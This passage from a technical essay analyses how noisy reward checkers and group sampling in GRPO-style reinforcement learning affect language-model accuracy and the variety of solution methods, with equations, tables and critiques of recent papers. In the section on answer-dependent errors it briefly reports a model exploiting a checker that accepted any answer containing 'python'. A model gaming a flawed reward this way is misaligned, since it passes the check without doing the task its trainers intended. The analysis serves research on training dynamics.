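The direction is right in every row. The gain at $J = 0$ is three or four problems out of 594. The version that Rad and colleagues published at the International Conference on Machine Learning adds a test with a different algorithm, proximal policy optimization, on grade-school mathematics. A 7-billion-parameter model started at about 24%. It rose to 63–64% with positive $J$, ended at 21–22% with $J$ near zero, and fell to 1–3% with $J = -0.1$.

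The sign of $J$ predicted the direction of the Python runs, but its size did not predict how much damage a misleading checker would do. If we treat the whole benchmark as one prompt with $p = 0.872$ and choose the learning rate that reproduces the gain of the clean run, the equation predicts a loss of about half a point for $J = -0.1$. The actual loss was 12.6 points. The equation also predicts that a collapse slows down as accuracy approaches zero, but the model lost nearly all its accuracy. Rad and colleagues suspect that failing models write longer answers, which the training software cuts off and scores as zero, pushing the effective $J$ further down. Shared weights may also contribute, since a single way of producing broken code could spread across all prompts at once.

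### Does noise change only the speed?

Rad and colleagues summarize their theory as "rate, not fate", meaning that as long as $J$ is positive, noise delays learning but does not change where it ends. This is true of the equation. If we measure time on a clock that runs at speed $\eta J/\sigma(p)$, the equation becomes $dp/d\tau = -[p(1-p)]^2$ for every positive $J$, so all runs follow the same path to $p = 0$.

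The Python runs stopped far too early to confirm it. Even the clean run reached only 20.8%. By the same crude scaling as before, it would have needed about 4,000 steps to reach 50% and 8,800 to reach 90%. After 1,410 steps, the noisy runs would be behind the clean one whether noise had slowed them or lowered the level they would eventually reach. Rad and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell what the runs would have converged to.

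Their mathematics runs are better evidence, since the model ended at about the same accuracy with $J = 0.3$ as with a perfect checker. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) also supports the claim. Egashira and colleagues trained two models to add decimal numbers, a task on which training with an accurate checker brings large gains, and made the checker misjudge at random 20% or 50% of either the correct or the wrong answers. Moderate noise delayed learning but did not significantly change final performance, although Gupta and Joshi note that one model ended lower when the checker rejected half its correct answers.

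The survey also describes an experiment in which Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 40% of the training questions. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. Reversing every reward on a question is a harsher test than flipping rewards at random, because $J$ is −1 on the reversed questions and 1 on the others. If each prompt were a separate population, the model would have learned to answer the reversed questions wrongly. Its success on new questions suggests that shared weights average the signal over prompts, and the average $J$ was 0.2. When Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for half the questions, making the average $J$ zero, the model learned nothing.

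Other results are harder to reconcile with the claim. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the questions were reversed, although the average $J$ was 0.4. In experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues, which the survey also covers, independent flips lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model. Those runs had a fixed length and a KL penalty, and under such a penalty the theory itself predicts that final accuracy depends on $J$. They also lacked clipping, and restoring it recovered about 6 points in a short test.

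In *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether extra computation makes up for a noisy checker. They trained models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on grade-school mathematics, added false positives and false negatives at controlled rates, and increased the number of rollouts per prompt. The gap in accuracy between noisy and clean checkers persisted, and the returns from extra rollouts diminished sharply. This counts against Rad and colleagues' advice that computation can compensate for noise, and against their claim that more rollouts speed up progress. It is weaker evidence against the equation, which does not include group size. More rollouts make each step less random and leave fewer groups without signal, but past that point the checker determines progress per step. A direct test of the equation would keep the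 group size fixed and train the noisy runs for several times as many steps.

Noise need not lower the final accuracy, but it usually lowers the accuracy reached in a run of fixed length, and some models are far more sensitive to noise than the equation implies.

### Which errors do more harm

Of the two Python settings with $J = 0.3$, the run with only false negatives reached 16.0% accuracy and the run with only false positives reached 14.6%, a difference of eight validation problems. In their preprint, Rad and colleagues say that this fits the rates they derive for late training, but if late training were the relevant phase, those rates predict that the run with only false positives should have finished ahead. Without false negatives, nearly all rewards are 1 once the model is nearly always right, so $\sigma$ shrinks towards zero, the gap $J/\sigma$ grows, and the wrong-answer mass falls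 as $1/t^2$. With false negatives, $\sigma$ stays well above zero and the wrong-answer mass falls only as $1/t$.

The explanation lies in early training, since the model was still wrong about 80% of the time when the best run stopped. At the starting point, $p = 0.872$, the two settings compare as follows:

- With false negatives only, 30% of the correct programs pass and no wrong ones do. The share that passes is $q = 0.3 \times 0.128 = 0.038$, so $\sigma = 0.19$ and $J/\sigma = 1.56$.
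- With false positives only, all the correct programs pass and so do 70% of the wrong ones. The share that passes is $q = 0.128 + 0.7 \times 0.872 = 0.738$, so $\sigma = 0.44$ and $J/\sigma = 0.68$.

Learning should therefore start more than twice as fast with false negatives as with false positives. Rad and colleagues also observed faster learning with false negatives. Rewards are rare in that case but always go to correct programs, and dividing by a small standard deviation turns each one into a large advantage. With false positives, most rewards go to wrong programs. The conference version no longer appeals to late-time rates and attributes the difference to $\sigma(p)$.

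However, this calculation gives $J/\sigma = 1.54$ for the run with $J = 0.7$, about the same as for the false-negative run, even though the $J = 0.7$ run finished 2.6 points higher. Much of the discrepancy comes from treating a group of eight as if it were large. When only 3.8% of programs pass, 73% of groups contain no reward and contribute nothing. If we average over all possible groups of eight, the gap in advantage becomes $J\,\mathbb{E}[s]/\sigma^2$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the rewards within a group. This gap is 2.26 for the clean run, 1.38 for $J = 0.7$, 0.75 for false negatives and 0.60 for false positives, which matches the order in which the four runs finished. The difference between false negatives and false positives is also much smaller by this measure than by $J/\sigma$, which was 1.56 for false negatives and 0.68 for false positives.

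Which kind of error slows learning more should change as the model improves. For two checkers with the same $J$, one making only false negatives and the other only false positives, the values of $\sigma$ are equal at $p = 1/2$. False negatives slow learning more above that point, and false positives do below it. With $J = 0.3$ and a model that is right 95% of the time, the large-group value of $J/\sigma$ is 0.66 with false negatives and 2.47 with false positives. Mitsuhashi and colleagues found that false negatives did more harm, the reverse of the Python result. The equation accounts for both findings if the models in the Mitsuhashi study were already solving most of the training problems.

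### When errors depend on the answer

All of this assumes that every correct mode passes the checker at the same rate, TPR, and every wrong mode at the same rate, FPR. Rad and colleagues ensured this by flipping test results at random, but ordinary checkers make systematic mistakes. A rule may reject every correct answer written in an unusual notation, and a missing unit test lets the same bug through in every program that has it. Gupta and Joshi report that the failures of one set of answer checkers had a correlation of 0.53 among the eight rollouts of a group, although the difficulty of the question may explain some of this.

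If pass rates differ between modes, each mode has its own fitness, and $J$ is an average over the current policy. Suppose a checker accepts 90% of correct answers, every answer from one wrong mode, and no other wrong answers. If that mode makes up 1% of the wrong answers, the false-positive rate is 0.01 and $J$ is 0.89. The equation then predicts steady learning, but that wrong mode has a higher expected reward than any correct one. Egashira and colleagues produced a failure of this kind with a checker that accepted any answer containing the word "python", and accuracy fell almost to zero.

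## Competition among equally correct answers

Suppose algebra and geometry both solve a problem every time, so every answer by either method earns a reward of 1. The average reward is then the same whether the model uses algebra for all of its correct answers or for half of them. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) points out that a policy that maximizes reward gives probability only to the highest-scoring answers. If several answers tie for the highest score, reward alone does not determine how the probability is divided among them, and the division depends on the path training takes. In January 2026, two groups published opposite accounts of that path for GRPO.

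### One set of advantages, two predictions

Both groups give every correct mode the same average advantage $A$. They differ over what this advantage does to a mode's logit. In the softmax-gradient flow that Rad and colleagues use, the logit of mode $i$ changes at the rate $\eta\pi_i(A-\bar A)$. The logarithm of the ratio between two modes is the difference between their logits, so for two modes with equal advantages

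$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_j} = \eta\,(\pi_i-\pi_j)(A-\bar A)$$

If algebra has 30% of the probability and geometry 20%, algebra's logit rises 1.5 times as fast as geometry's. The ratio of their probabilities therefore grows, which further widens the difference in how fast their logits rise.

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar use the replicator equation, in which a mode's logit moves at the rate $\eta(A-\bar A)$ regardless of how common the mode is. The logits of the two correct answers then rise equally fast, so the ratio of their probabilities stays at 3 to 2 while the wrong answers disappear. They call this "proportional curation".

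So the disagreement comes from the assumed geometry of the gradient step, not from the reward or the normalization within groups. Plain gradient steps with Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar's GRPO advantages would produce a winner-takes-all outcome.

With more than two correct modes, let $y_i$ be mode $i$'s share of the correct answers. In the softmax-gradient flow, this share grows when it is above the concentration $\sum_j y_j^2$ and shrinks when it is below. With shares of 45%, 40% and 15%, the concentration is 0.385, so the second mode gains at first along with the leader. But Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) prove in *G2RPO* that the order of the correct modes never changes and that a sole leader ends up with the entire share. An exact tie would last, but any disturbance breaks it.

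The equation for the shares has the form of the replicator equation, with each mode's share as its fitness. Biologists call this positive frequency dependence, which means that a type does well because it is already common.

### A 60/40 start

How fast the leader takes over depends on how much the model still has to learn. The following calculation comes from neither group, but it needs only Rad and colleagues' equations. Let $S_{\text{right}}$ be the concentration of the correct modes and $S_{\text{wrong}}$ that of the wrong ones. On a clock $\tau$ that runs at speed $\eta\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, the equations are

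$$\frac{dy_i}{d\tau} = y_i\,(y_i - S_{\text{right}}), \qquad \frac{d}{d\tau}\log\frac{p}{1-p} = -(S_{\text{right}}+S_{\text{wrong}})$$

From the first equation, $1/y_i$ changes at the rate $S_{\text{right}}/y_i - 1$. Subtracting the rates for two modes cancels the 1:

$$\frac{d}{d\tau}\left(\frac{1}{y_2}-\frac{1}{y_1}\right) = S_{\text{right}}\left(\frac{1}{y_2}-\frac{1}{y_1}\right)$$

The quantity in brackets therefore grows at the relative rate $S_{\text{right}}$. If the wrong answers are spread thinly over many modes, $S_{\text{wrong}}$ is close to zero, and $p/(1-p)$ shrinks at that same rate. Their product then stays constant:

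$$\left(\frac{1}{y_2}-\frac{1}{y_1}\right)\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{y_1-y_2}{y_1y_2}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p} = \text{constant}$$

A model that is right half the time might use algebra for 60% of its correct answers and geometry for 40%. The constant is then $1/0.4 - 1/0.6 = 0.833$. When the wrong-answer mass falls to 10%, $p/(1-p)$ is 1/9, so the difference of the reciprocals must be 7.5, and algebra makes up 88% of the correct answers. The table gives the split at several stages, with a second row for the case where all the wrong answers belong to a single mode.

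| | $p=0.5$ | $p=0.25$ | $p=0.1$ | $p=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax-gradient flow, many rare wrong modes | 60/40 | 74/26 | 88/12 | 99/1 |
| Softmax-gradient flow, one wrong mode | 60/40 | 64/36 | 69/31 | 83/17 |
| Replicator equation | 60/40 | 60/40 | 60/40 | 60/40 |

Probability concentrates more slowly in the second row because a single wrong mode loses probability quickly, which leaves the correct modes less time to compete. The competition stops once every answer in a group is correct, so the leading mode takes all the probability only in the limit where errors vanish. In the first row, geometry's share of the correct answers approaches 1.2 times $p$, so geometry becomes about as rare as all the mistakes combined, even though it always works.

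Geometry's decline is easy to miss early on because its share of all answers first rises, from 20% to about 21%, as both correct methods gain share from wrong answers. It then falls to 10% when $p = 0.1$ and to 1% when $p = 0.01$. Under the replicator equation, the share would instead keep rising, to 36% and almost 40% at those values of $p$.

How much the split between correct answers widens depends on how far accuracy moves. The learning rate, GRPO's division by the standard deviation, and random noise in the checker (as long as $J$ is positive) do not appear in the constant, because each changes the speed of both equations by the same factor. If the model starts out wrong 90% of the time instead of 50%, the same 60/40 split reaches about 98.5 to 1.5 by the time $p$ is 10%. Rad and colleagues' model therefore predicts the greatest loss of variety on the questions where training helps most.

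### Why wrong answers even out

The formula for the ratio of two modes also holds for two wrong modes, where $A-\bar A$ is negative. If the model samples one wrong mode nine times as often as another, the more common mode's logit falls nine times as fast, so their probabilities move closer together. Suppose there is one correct mode and two wrong modes, and the wrong modes start with a combined probability of 0.5, split 90/10. Under the softmax-gradient flow, the split is 79/21 when their combined probability has fallen to 0.1, and 66/34 when it has fallen to 0.01. The replicator equation lowers both at the same relative rate, so the split stays at 90/10.

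Under the softmax-gradient flow, a model's correct answers should therefore become less varied while its wrong answers become more varied. If the checker is so bad that $J$ is negative, both trends reverse. The correct modes even out as they disappear, and the most common wrong mode comes to dominate.

### STaR and DPO

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar consider GRPO alongside two other algorithms, STaR and DPO. STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner) trains a model to imitate its own correct solutions. DPO (direct preference optimization) trains it on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. Each of the three algorithms assigns every answer a score, and the log-ratio of two answers' probabilities changes at a rate equal to the difference between their scores. The table shows what follows without an entropy bonus, and includes Rad and colleagues' version of GRPO for comparison.

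| | Correct modes | Wrong modes |
|---|---|---|
| STaR (Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar) | the largest takes over | keep their ratios |
| GRPO (Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar) | keep their ratios | keep their ratios |
| DPO (Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar) | even out | become more unequal |
| GRPO (Rad and colleagues) | the largest takes over | even out |

For STaR, two correct answers differ in score by the difference between their shares of the correct total. Rad and colleagues derive the same law for GRPO, apart from the time scale. The 60/40 example gives the same numbers as the first row of the earlier table, 88/12 and 99/1, however the wrong answers are distributed.

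The contrast between STaR and GRPO nevertheless comes largely from how the scores are defined. In both algorithms, a common answer contributes to more updates because the model samples it more often. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar include this frequency in the STaR score, which the replicator equation then multiplies by the answer's probability again. They leave the frequency out of the GRPO score. If we treat the two algorithms alike, both favour the larger mode under plain gradient steps on the mode logits, and both preserve the ratio between modes under natural-gradient steps. Imitation need not cause one method to displace the others. If a model generates 600 correct solutions by algebra and 400 by geometry and learns to reproduce that collection exactly, it will use the two methods in a ratio of 60 to 40.

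The DPO score of a correct answer falls as its probability rises, so rarer correct answers catch up. For wrong answers the sign flips, and the rarest are pushed down hardest. This result depends on the simplifying assumption that all answers are measured against one common reference level. The usual DPO loss instead compares each answer's probability with its probability under the reference model. Under that loss, two correct answers split 60/40 in the reference model would start with equal scores, and the score would not pull them towards 50/50.

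### Which flow a network follows

Rad and colleagues' assumption is closer to what the GRPO update does, since developers do not normally take natural-gradient steps. It also has a concrete meaning at the level of individual tokens. Two solutions often diverge at a single token, for example where one begins with "Let" and the other with "Draw". There the model applies a softmax to a list of logits, and a plain gradient step on those logits would include the extra factor of probability. But training changes the model's weights, which moves many logits together, so the argument shows only that some pull towards the leading solution is plausible.

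The optimizer probably weakens that pull. Adam's square-root scaling for rare modes lies halfway between the two theories. If it also held for common modes, the more common correct answer would still take over, but later. The 60/40 split would become about 75/25 at $p = 0.1$ and 93/7 at $p = 0.01$, with the wrong answers spread thinly.

It is also unclear what counts as the leader. Suppose algebra makes up 60% of the correct answers but comes in ten equally common versions, each with its own logit, while geometry makes up 40% and comes in two. Each version of geometry then has a 20% share, and each version of algebra has 6%. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar show that under STaR, a method grows according to the average share of its versions, weighted by how often they occur. That average is 20% for geometry and 6% for algebra, so geometry gains although it is the less common method. The softmax-gradient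 flow behaves the same way, so it would favour methods that the model always writes in nearly the same words. In this example, an experimenter who counted only methods would see the less common one win.

Competition between answers is not necessarily confined to a single prompt. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model with 1.5 billion parameters answered 64 ten-option questions with a single letter. Training drove most of the questions to the same letter, so the researchers treat each run as one sample of one shared softmax. The reward was for agreement among the samples, not for correctness, which favours a common letter by design. The result is therefore little evidence about competition between equally rewarded answers, but it shows that the winning answer on one question can depend on which answers are common on the others.

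### Telling the accounts apart

The most direct test is still to repeat the training from a 60/40 start. Ten runs might be enough, since the leader would have only a 0.6% chance of winning all ten through sampling noise alone. The runs could also stop before one method vanishes. When $p$ reaches 10%, the leader's share of the correct answers would still average about 60% over many runs under pure drift, but would be between 69% and 88% under the softmax-gradient flow, depending on how the wrong answers are distributed.

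Plotting the split against accuracy instead of training steps would give a second test. In the softmax-gradient flow, runs with different learning rates should fall on the same curve. If drift is responsible, smaller steps or larger groups should preserve more variety at the same accuracy.

Wrong answers allow a cleaner comparison than correct ones because answers that always fail all earn exactly zero. Two correct methods may differ slightly in how often they succeed, and the better one would then spread under either theory. If common mistakes become less frequent relative to rare ones during training, that supports the softmax-gradient flow. But an accurate model makes few mistakes, so an experimenter would need a very large number of samples to measure their proportions late in training.

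Researchers could also examine a single training step on a large batch. They could take two equally successful methods, one four times as common as the other, and check whether that ratio changes after the step. It should rise under the softmax-gradient flow and stay the same under the replicator equation. Comparing three or more equally successful methods would also show how strongly a method's frequency affects its growth, and so measure the optimizer's effective geometry.

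Studying this competition requires counting the methods behind the correct answers. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) proposes the effective number of successful modes, which is the exponential of the entropy over methods among correct answers. It excludes answers that reach the right result by invalid reasoning. A 60/40 split between two methods counts as 1.96 methods, 88/12 as 1.44 and 99/1 as 1.06. Moving probability from wrong answers to correct ones does not change this number if the methods keep the same proportions among correct answers, so the measure distinguishes ordinary learning from a loss of variety. Identifying the winning method would also require tracking each method by name.

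The experiments behind the two theories do not show which is right. Rad and colleagues ran each setting of their Python experiment five times, but they report accuracy, not which way of solving a problem prevailed. Even if the initial leader had won all five times, drift from a 60/40 start would produce that result 8% of the time. They do count clusters of correct answers in *G2RPO*, and find that GRPO reduces the number of clusters, as both theories predict. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar tested their theory on a simulated policy with twelve possible answers, eight of them correct, using five random seeds. They ran GRPO both as a replicator step and as plain gradient steps on softmax logits. The gradient version should include the pull towards the leader. They describe its steps as near-neutral, but a weak systematic pull can look neutral from one step to the next, and they do not report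 whether the answer that took over had led at the start.

Experiments with real language models show fast takeovers but don't identify the cause. *Echo Chamber* (2025) trained models from scratch on mixtures of mathematics datasets with different answer formats, then applied proximal policy optimization on grade-school problems. The models soon wrote almost exclusively in the format of one dataset. With one mixture, this happened within the first pass through the problems, while accuracy was rising fastest. With a stronger KL penalty, a 150-million-parameter model kept some answers in a second format and reached about the same final accuracy.

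Such a quick takeover looks more like selection than drift. But the winning format may have led to correct answers more often, which would have given it a real advantage in reward. The timing fits that explanation, since accuracy would rise fastest while a more reliable format replaced a less reliable one. Reversing the starting shares would distinguish selection for the more reliable format from selection for the more common one. If format A wins from both 60/40 and 40/60, it is probably the better format. If whichever format starts ahead wins both times, its starting frequency decided the outcome.

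## Random drift from small groups

Chance may also determine which method wins, because each group is a small sample. If six of a group's eight rollouts are correct, and the model uses algebra and geometry equally often, the correct rollouts split three to three in only 31% of cases. In the rest, one method appears more often by chance, and the training step reinforces it more. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar attribute GRPO's loss of variety to this drift. Rad and colleagues treat the drift as noise around a mean flow that already favours the most common method.

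### The noise in one step

Let $\hat\pi_i$ be the share of a group's rollouts that fall in mode $i$. A single rollout is in mode $i$ with probability $\pi_i$, which gives a variance of $\pi_i(1-\pi_i)$. It cannot be in two modes at once, so the covariance between modes $i$ and $j$ is $-\pi_i\pi_j$. Averaging over $G$ independent rollouts divides everything by $G$:

$$\text{Cov}(\hat\pi) = \frac{\text{Diag}(\pi) - \pi\pi^\top}{G} = \frac{C}{G}$$

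The same matrix $C$ also turns advantages into changes in probability. For two modes, the sampling variance is the Wright-Fisher variance $x(1-x)/N$ with $N = G$. If a model uses algebra 60% of the time, the share of algebra in a group of eight typically differs from 60% by 17 percentage points, and in a group of 64 by 6.

Both papers build a stochastic equation on this covariance. Rad and colleagues write

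$$d\pi = (\text{mean flow})\,dt + \eta\sqrt{\frac{\nu}{G}}\;C^{1/2}\,dW$$

where $dW$ is a list of independent normal increments with variance $dt$, and $\nu$ sets the speed of the diffusion. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar write the noise for a batch of $B$ samples as

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt B}\Big(\sqrt{\pi_i}\,dW_i - \pi_i\sum_k\sqrt{\pi_k}\,dW_k\Big)$$

The bracket has covariance $C$ per unit of time, so the two expressions have the same form, except that the learning rate multiplies the noise in the first and does not appear in the second.

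Part of this difference comes from how the two papers measure time. In their appendix, Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar start from an update that adds $\eta$ times the sampling error to the policy, so each step contributes a variance of $\eta^2 C/B$. They count each step as $\eta$ units of time, so one unit contains $1/\eta$ steps and accumulates a variance of $\eta C/B$, and the noise scales as $\sqrt{\eta/B}$. Rad and colleagues count each step as one unit and get $\eta/\sqrt G$, which is the same amount of noise. The factor $1/\sqrt B$ in the main text of Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar is correct only for $\eta = 1$, when each step replaces the policy with the sample frequencies.

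The amount of drift also depends on the type of update step. Rad and colleagues derive the covariance of the update to the logits and then use it for the probabilities. This is correct for a replicator step, but under plain gradient steps the softmax multiplies the covariance by $C$ on each side, giving $\eta^2C^3/G$. For a mode with 1% probability and one rival, the standard deviation of the noise is then about 50 times smaller than the Wright-Fisher formula gives. The mean flow shrinks by the same factor.

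### Effective population size

A training step with Wright-Fisher noise has a variance of $\eta^2x(1-x)/G$. Setting this equal to $x(1-x)/N$ gives the effective population size, with steps as generations:

$$N_e = \frac{G}{\eta^2}$$

For $G = 8$ and $\eta = 0.1$ this is 800. (Here $\eta$ is the step size for modes. The learning rate that engineers set, $10^{-6}$ in the Python runs of Rad and colleagues, applies to the network's weights.) But selection also takes longer with a smaller step size, roughly $1/\eta$ steps, and the variance that builds up over those steps is proportional to $\eta/G$. At a given level of accuracy, halving the step size should therefore reduce drift as much as doubling the group size.

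A single prompt is also an odd unit for this calculation. The Python runs went through the training problems twice, so each problem supplied only two groups of eight rollouts, and nearly all the change on any one problem must have come from training on the others. When many prompts share a preference, the relevant sample is closer to the whole batch, and chance differences between groups partly cancel out.

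### When the errors run out

These formulas assume that every rollout adds noise. Rad and colleagues say that normalizing the advantages changes the size of the noise only by a factor of order one. This fails among correct modes late in training, when most groups contain only correct rollouts and produce no update.

We can work out the effect exactly. The advantages in a group sum to zero, so the logit of a correct mode $i$ changes by

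$$\Delta\theta_i = \frac{\eta}{G}\,A_{\text{right}}\,n_i$$

where $n_i$ is the number of rollouts in that mode and $A_{\text{right}}$ is the advantage of a correct answer. With four solutions by algebra, two by geometry and two wrong answers, $A_{\text{right}}$ is 0.58 and algebra gains $0.14\eta$ on geometry.

Suppose $R$ of the rollouts are correct, and two correct modes have shares $y_1$ and $y_2$ of the correct answers. Then $n_1$ has variance $Ry_1y_2$, and $A_{\text{right}}^2 = (G-R)/R$. The product is $(G-R)\,y_1y_2$, so the drift among correct answers is proportional to the number of wrong answers in the group. Averaging over groups, a replicator step gives the split between correct modes an effective population size of

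$$N_e = \frac{G\,(1-p)^2}{\eta^2\,(p-p^G)}$$

For $G = 8$ and $\eta = 0.1$, this is about 17 at $p = 0.9$, 400 at $p = 0.5$, 6,500 at $p = 0.1$ and 78,000 at $p = 0.01$.

Drift is therefore strong when correct answers are rare and almost stops once they are common. Integrating along the replicator equation's path for $p$, with groups large enough to ignore $p^G$, gives the total loss. Over the whole of training, the chance that two correct answers use different methods falls on average to a fraction

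$$\exp\!\left[-\frac{2\eta}{3G}\Big(\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\Big)^{3/2}\right]$$

of its starting value, where $p_0$ is the initial wrong-answer mass. With the same $G$ and $\eta$, a prompt that starts at 50% correct loses less than 1% of its variety. One that starts at 10% correct loses about a fifth. This is a serious problem for the claim that GRPO collapses through drift alone, at least on prompts the model can already solve fairly often.

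The share of uniform groups depends on average accuracy and on how difficulty varies across the training set. If a model has a 50% chance of solving each problem, fewer than 1% of groups of eight are uniform. If it has a 99% chance on half the problems and a 1% chance on the rest, 92% are uniform, although average accuracy is still 50%. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* introduces the advantage collapse rate, the proportion of training batches with ineffective gradients, to measure this waste. In models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, the rate strongly predicted stalled training and final performance in mathematics.

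*Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* proposes adding virtual reward samples to uniform groups, which reduced the collapse rate by 58–63% and raised accuracy by 4 to 6 points. The added samples could also bring drift back. If the virtual sample in an all-correct group counts as a failure, all the real rollouts get a positive advantage $A$, and mode $i$'s logit changes by $\eta A(n_i/G - \pi_i)$. This change is zero on average, so it shifts probability among the modes at random without teaching the model which ones work.

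A checker that rejects correct answers at random has a similar effect. At a 10% rejection rate, 57% of all-correct groups of eight receive a mix of both rewards. Since the rejections do not depend on the method, the mean flow is zero and only drift remains, with an effective size of about 1,400 for a replicator step at $\eta = 0.1$. This noise does not fade as the model improves, nor does the noise when all rewards are random.

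### How luck and selection combine

Under plain gradient steps, a small chance difference between two correct modes can grow large because the pull towards the leading mode amplifies it. Sampling noise adds a variance of about $4y_1y_2\,\eta^2p/G$ per step to the log ratio of the two modes. In the softmax-gradient flow with many rare wrong modes, $(1/y_2 - 1/y_1)\,(1-p)/p$ stays constant, so a gap that opens by chance early in training keeps widening as errors disappear.

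The table gives the typical outcome, one standard deviation from an even split, for two methods that start equally likely on a prompt the model answers correctly half the time. The step size is 0.1 throughout.

| | Errors at 10% | Errors at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Replicator step, $G=8$ | 54/46 | 55/45 |
| Replicator step, $G=64$ | 52/48 | 52/48 |
| Plain gradient step, $G=8$ | 69/31 | 95/5 |
| Plain gradient step, $G=64$ | 58/42 | 88/12 |

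With plain gradient steps, one method gets ahead by chance and selection then increases its lead. Groups eight times as large delay this but don't prevent it. But chance affects which method wins only if the methods start close together. For groups of eight, one standard deviation of accumulated luck is equivalent to starting at about 52.5/47.5 instead of 50/50. A method that starts ahead at 60/40 has a lead of four standard deviations, so it should win almost every time.

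### The single-arm collapse theorem

*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (Dang, Baek and colleagues, 2025) contains a theorem about the same combination of noise and self-reinforcement. It concerns a softmax policy with $K$ correct modes, which all earn 1, and one wrong mode, which earns 0. Without a KL penalty, and with a small enough step size, the probability of one of the correct modes almost surely tends to 1. The theorem covers GRPO and the older algorithm REINFORCE, which in this paper samples one answer per step and uses its raw reward.

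The proof first shows that the wrong mode disappears, since its logit can only go down. It then uses two properties of the updates among correct modes. The expected gain in a mode's logit is larger for more common modes, which Dang and colleagues call "self-enforcing". The updates also have a minimum amount of randomness as long as no mode dominates. The proof argues from these that the odds against the leading mode shrink on average at every step and can settle only at zero.

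In that last argument, Dang and colleagues show that the expected ratio of the leader to a rival rises, but this does not imply their conclusion that the expected ratio of the rival to the leader falls. If a ratio starts at 1 and is equally likely to double or halve, its expected value rises to 1.25, and so does that of its inverse. When two correct modes are equally probable, noise raises the expected value of both ratios, so the inequality in the proof is false.

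Dang and colleagues calculate a minimum size for the noise in GRPO, but only for groups that contain both right and wrong answers. Such groups become rare as the wrong mode disappears, so the noise per step has no fixed minimum.

The theorem's conclusion probably still holds for GRPO, but for a different reason. Mixed groups become rarer but never stop appearing. Each one favors the more common correct mode on average, with some noise that can break a tie, so one mode should eventually be far ahead. But each mixed group also makes the next one less likely, so the waiting times grow roughly exponentially. With groups of eight and an error rate of 0.1%, only about one group in 125 is mixed. We can therefore infer little about a run of a few thousand steps from a result about infinite training time.

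In the theorem's setup, GRPO subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation, although a later part of the proof does. Dividing by it affects how quickly the competition fades. In a group of eight with one error, a correct answer has an advantage of 0.125 without the division and 0.38 with it. Either way, the more common mode gets the larger expected push.

REINFORCE is a clearer example of collapse through drift. It subtracts no baseline, so a correct answer raises its own mode's logit even after the model stops making mistakes. The expected change in every logit is then zero, but the random changes continue until one mode has nearly all the probability. GRPO avoids this by subtracting the group mean, which makes the random changes zero as well once every answer is correct.

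### A simulation with twelve answers

The main numerical evidence for drift comes from a simulation by Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar with twelve possible answers. Eight are correct, and these form three clusters of three, three and two answers, each representing a different strategy. They ran each setting for 5,000 steps and counted a run as fixed when one answer reached 75% and one cluster reached 90%, averaged over 50 steps. For GRPO, the median time to fixation was about 4,700 steps with a batch of 16, while no run became fixed with a batch of 64.

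Drift predicts the slower loss of diversity with larger batches, but it is unclear which of the two GRPO updates produced these numbers. In the replicator version, every correct answer has fitness 1 and every wrong one has fitness 0, regardless of the sampled batch. This update therefore has no sampling noise, and the ratios between correct answers cannot drift. In the runs that add a small entropy term, these ratios move slowly towards equality.

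The fixation therefore most likely comes from the plain gradient version, which includes the pull towards the leader. Batch size also affects the outcome of these steps, as the table above shows, because smaller groups create a larger gap for selection to amplify. So the simulation does not separate drift from selection.

The drift was also slower than the Wright-Fisher equation predicts. With the listed step size of 0.15, a batch of 16 has an effective size of $16/0.15^2$, or about 711. Starting from eight equally common correct answers, a typical run should then meet the criterion after around 1,000 steps, well before 4,700. With a batch of 64, about two thirds of the runs should have met it by step 5,000. Something weakened the noise, and uniform groups are an obvious candidate, because the plain gradient version subtracts the group's mean reward and so makes no update when all the rewards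 are equal.

To isolate drift, the simulation would need replicator steps based on sampled rewards, without the softmax. A second version could use plain gradient steps from the same starting policy. If both versions lost variety equally fast, the softmax would matter little.

### Training on a model's own outputs

Drift has a much clearer role when a model learns by imitating samples from its predecessor. In the basic model in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026), a parent's knowledge is a distribution over separate items, such as facts or skills. The child sees $n$ samples from the parent and adopts the observed frequencies as its own distribution. This is exactly the Wright-Fisher process, with the training samples as the population. In that process, expected variety is multiplied by $1-1/n$ each generation, and Gilestro's simulations match this within 0.5%.

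The sample size is the effective population size here because the child keeps only the sample. With $n = 8$, half the variety is lost after about five generations. A replicator step with full Wright-Fisher noise, eight samples and $\eta = 0.1$ would take about 550 steps to lose as much. Drift from resampling also doesn't slow when every output is correct, so a model that repeatedly learned to reproduce a finite sample of its own correct solutions would keep losing methods at random long after GRPO had run out of mixed groups.

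Trained networks can lose variety more slowly or more quickly than the formula predicts. Gilestro's sequence generators, a recurrent and a feedforward network, lost it more slowly because they gave some probability to items they had never seen. An image generator concentrated on its most common outputs and lost variety faster. Trained only on its own images of handwritten digits, it went from thirty modes to one within fifteen generations. Adding a single adjustable bias to the copying step reproduced both results. The bias was a small mutation rate for the sequence generators and a sharpening of the distribution for the image generator.

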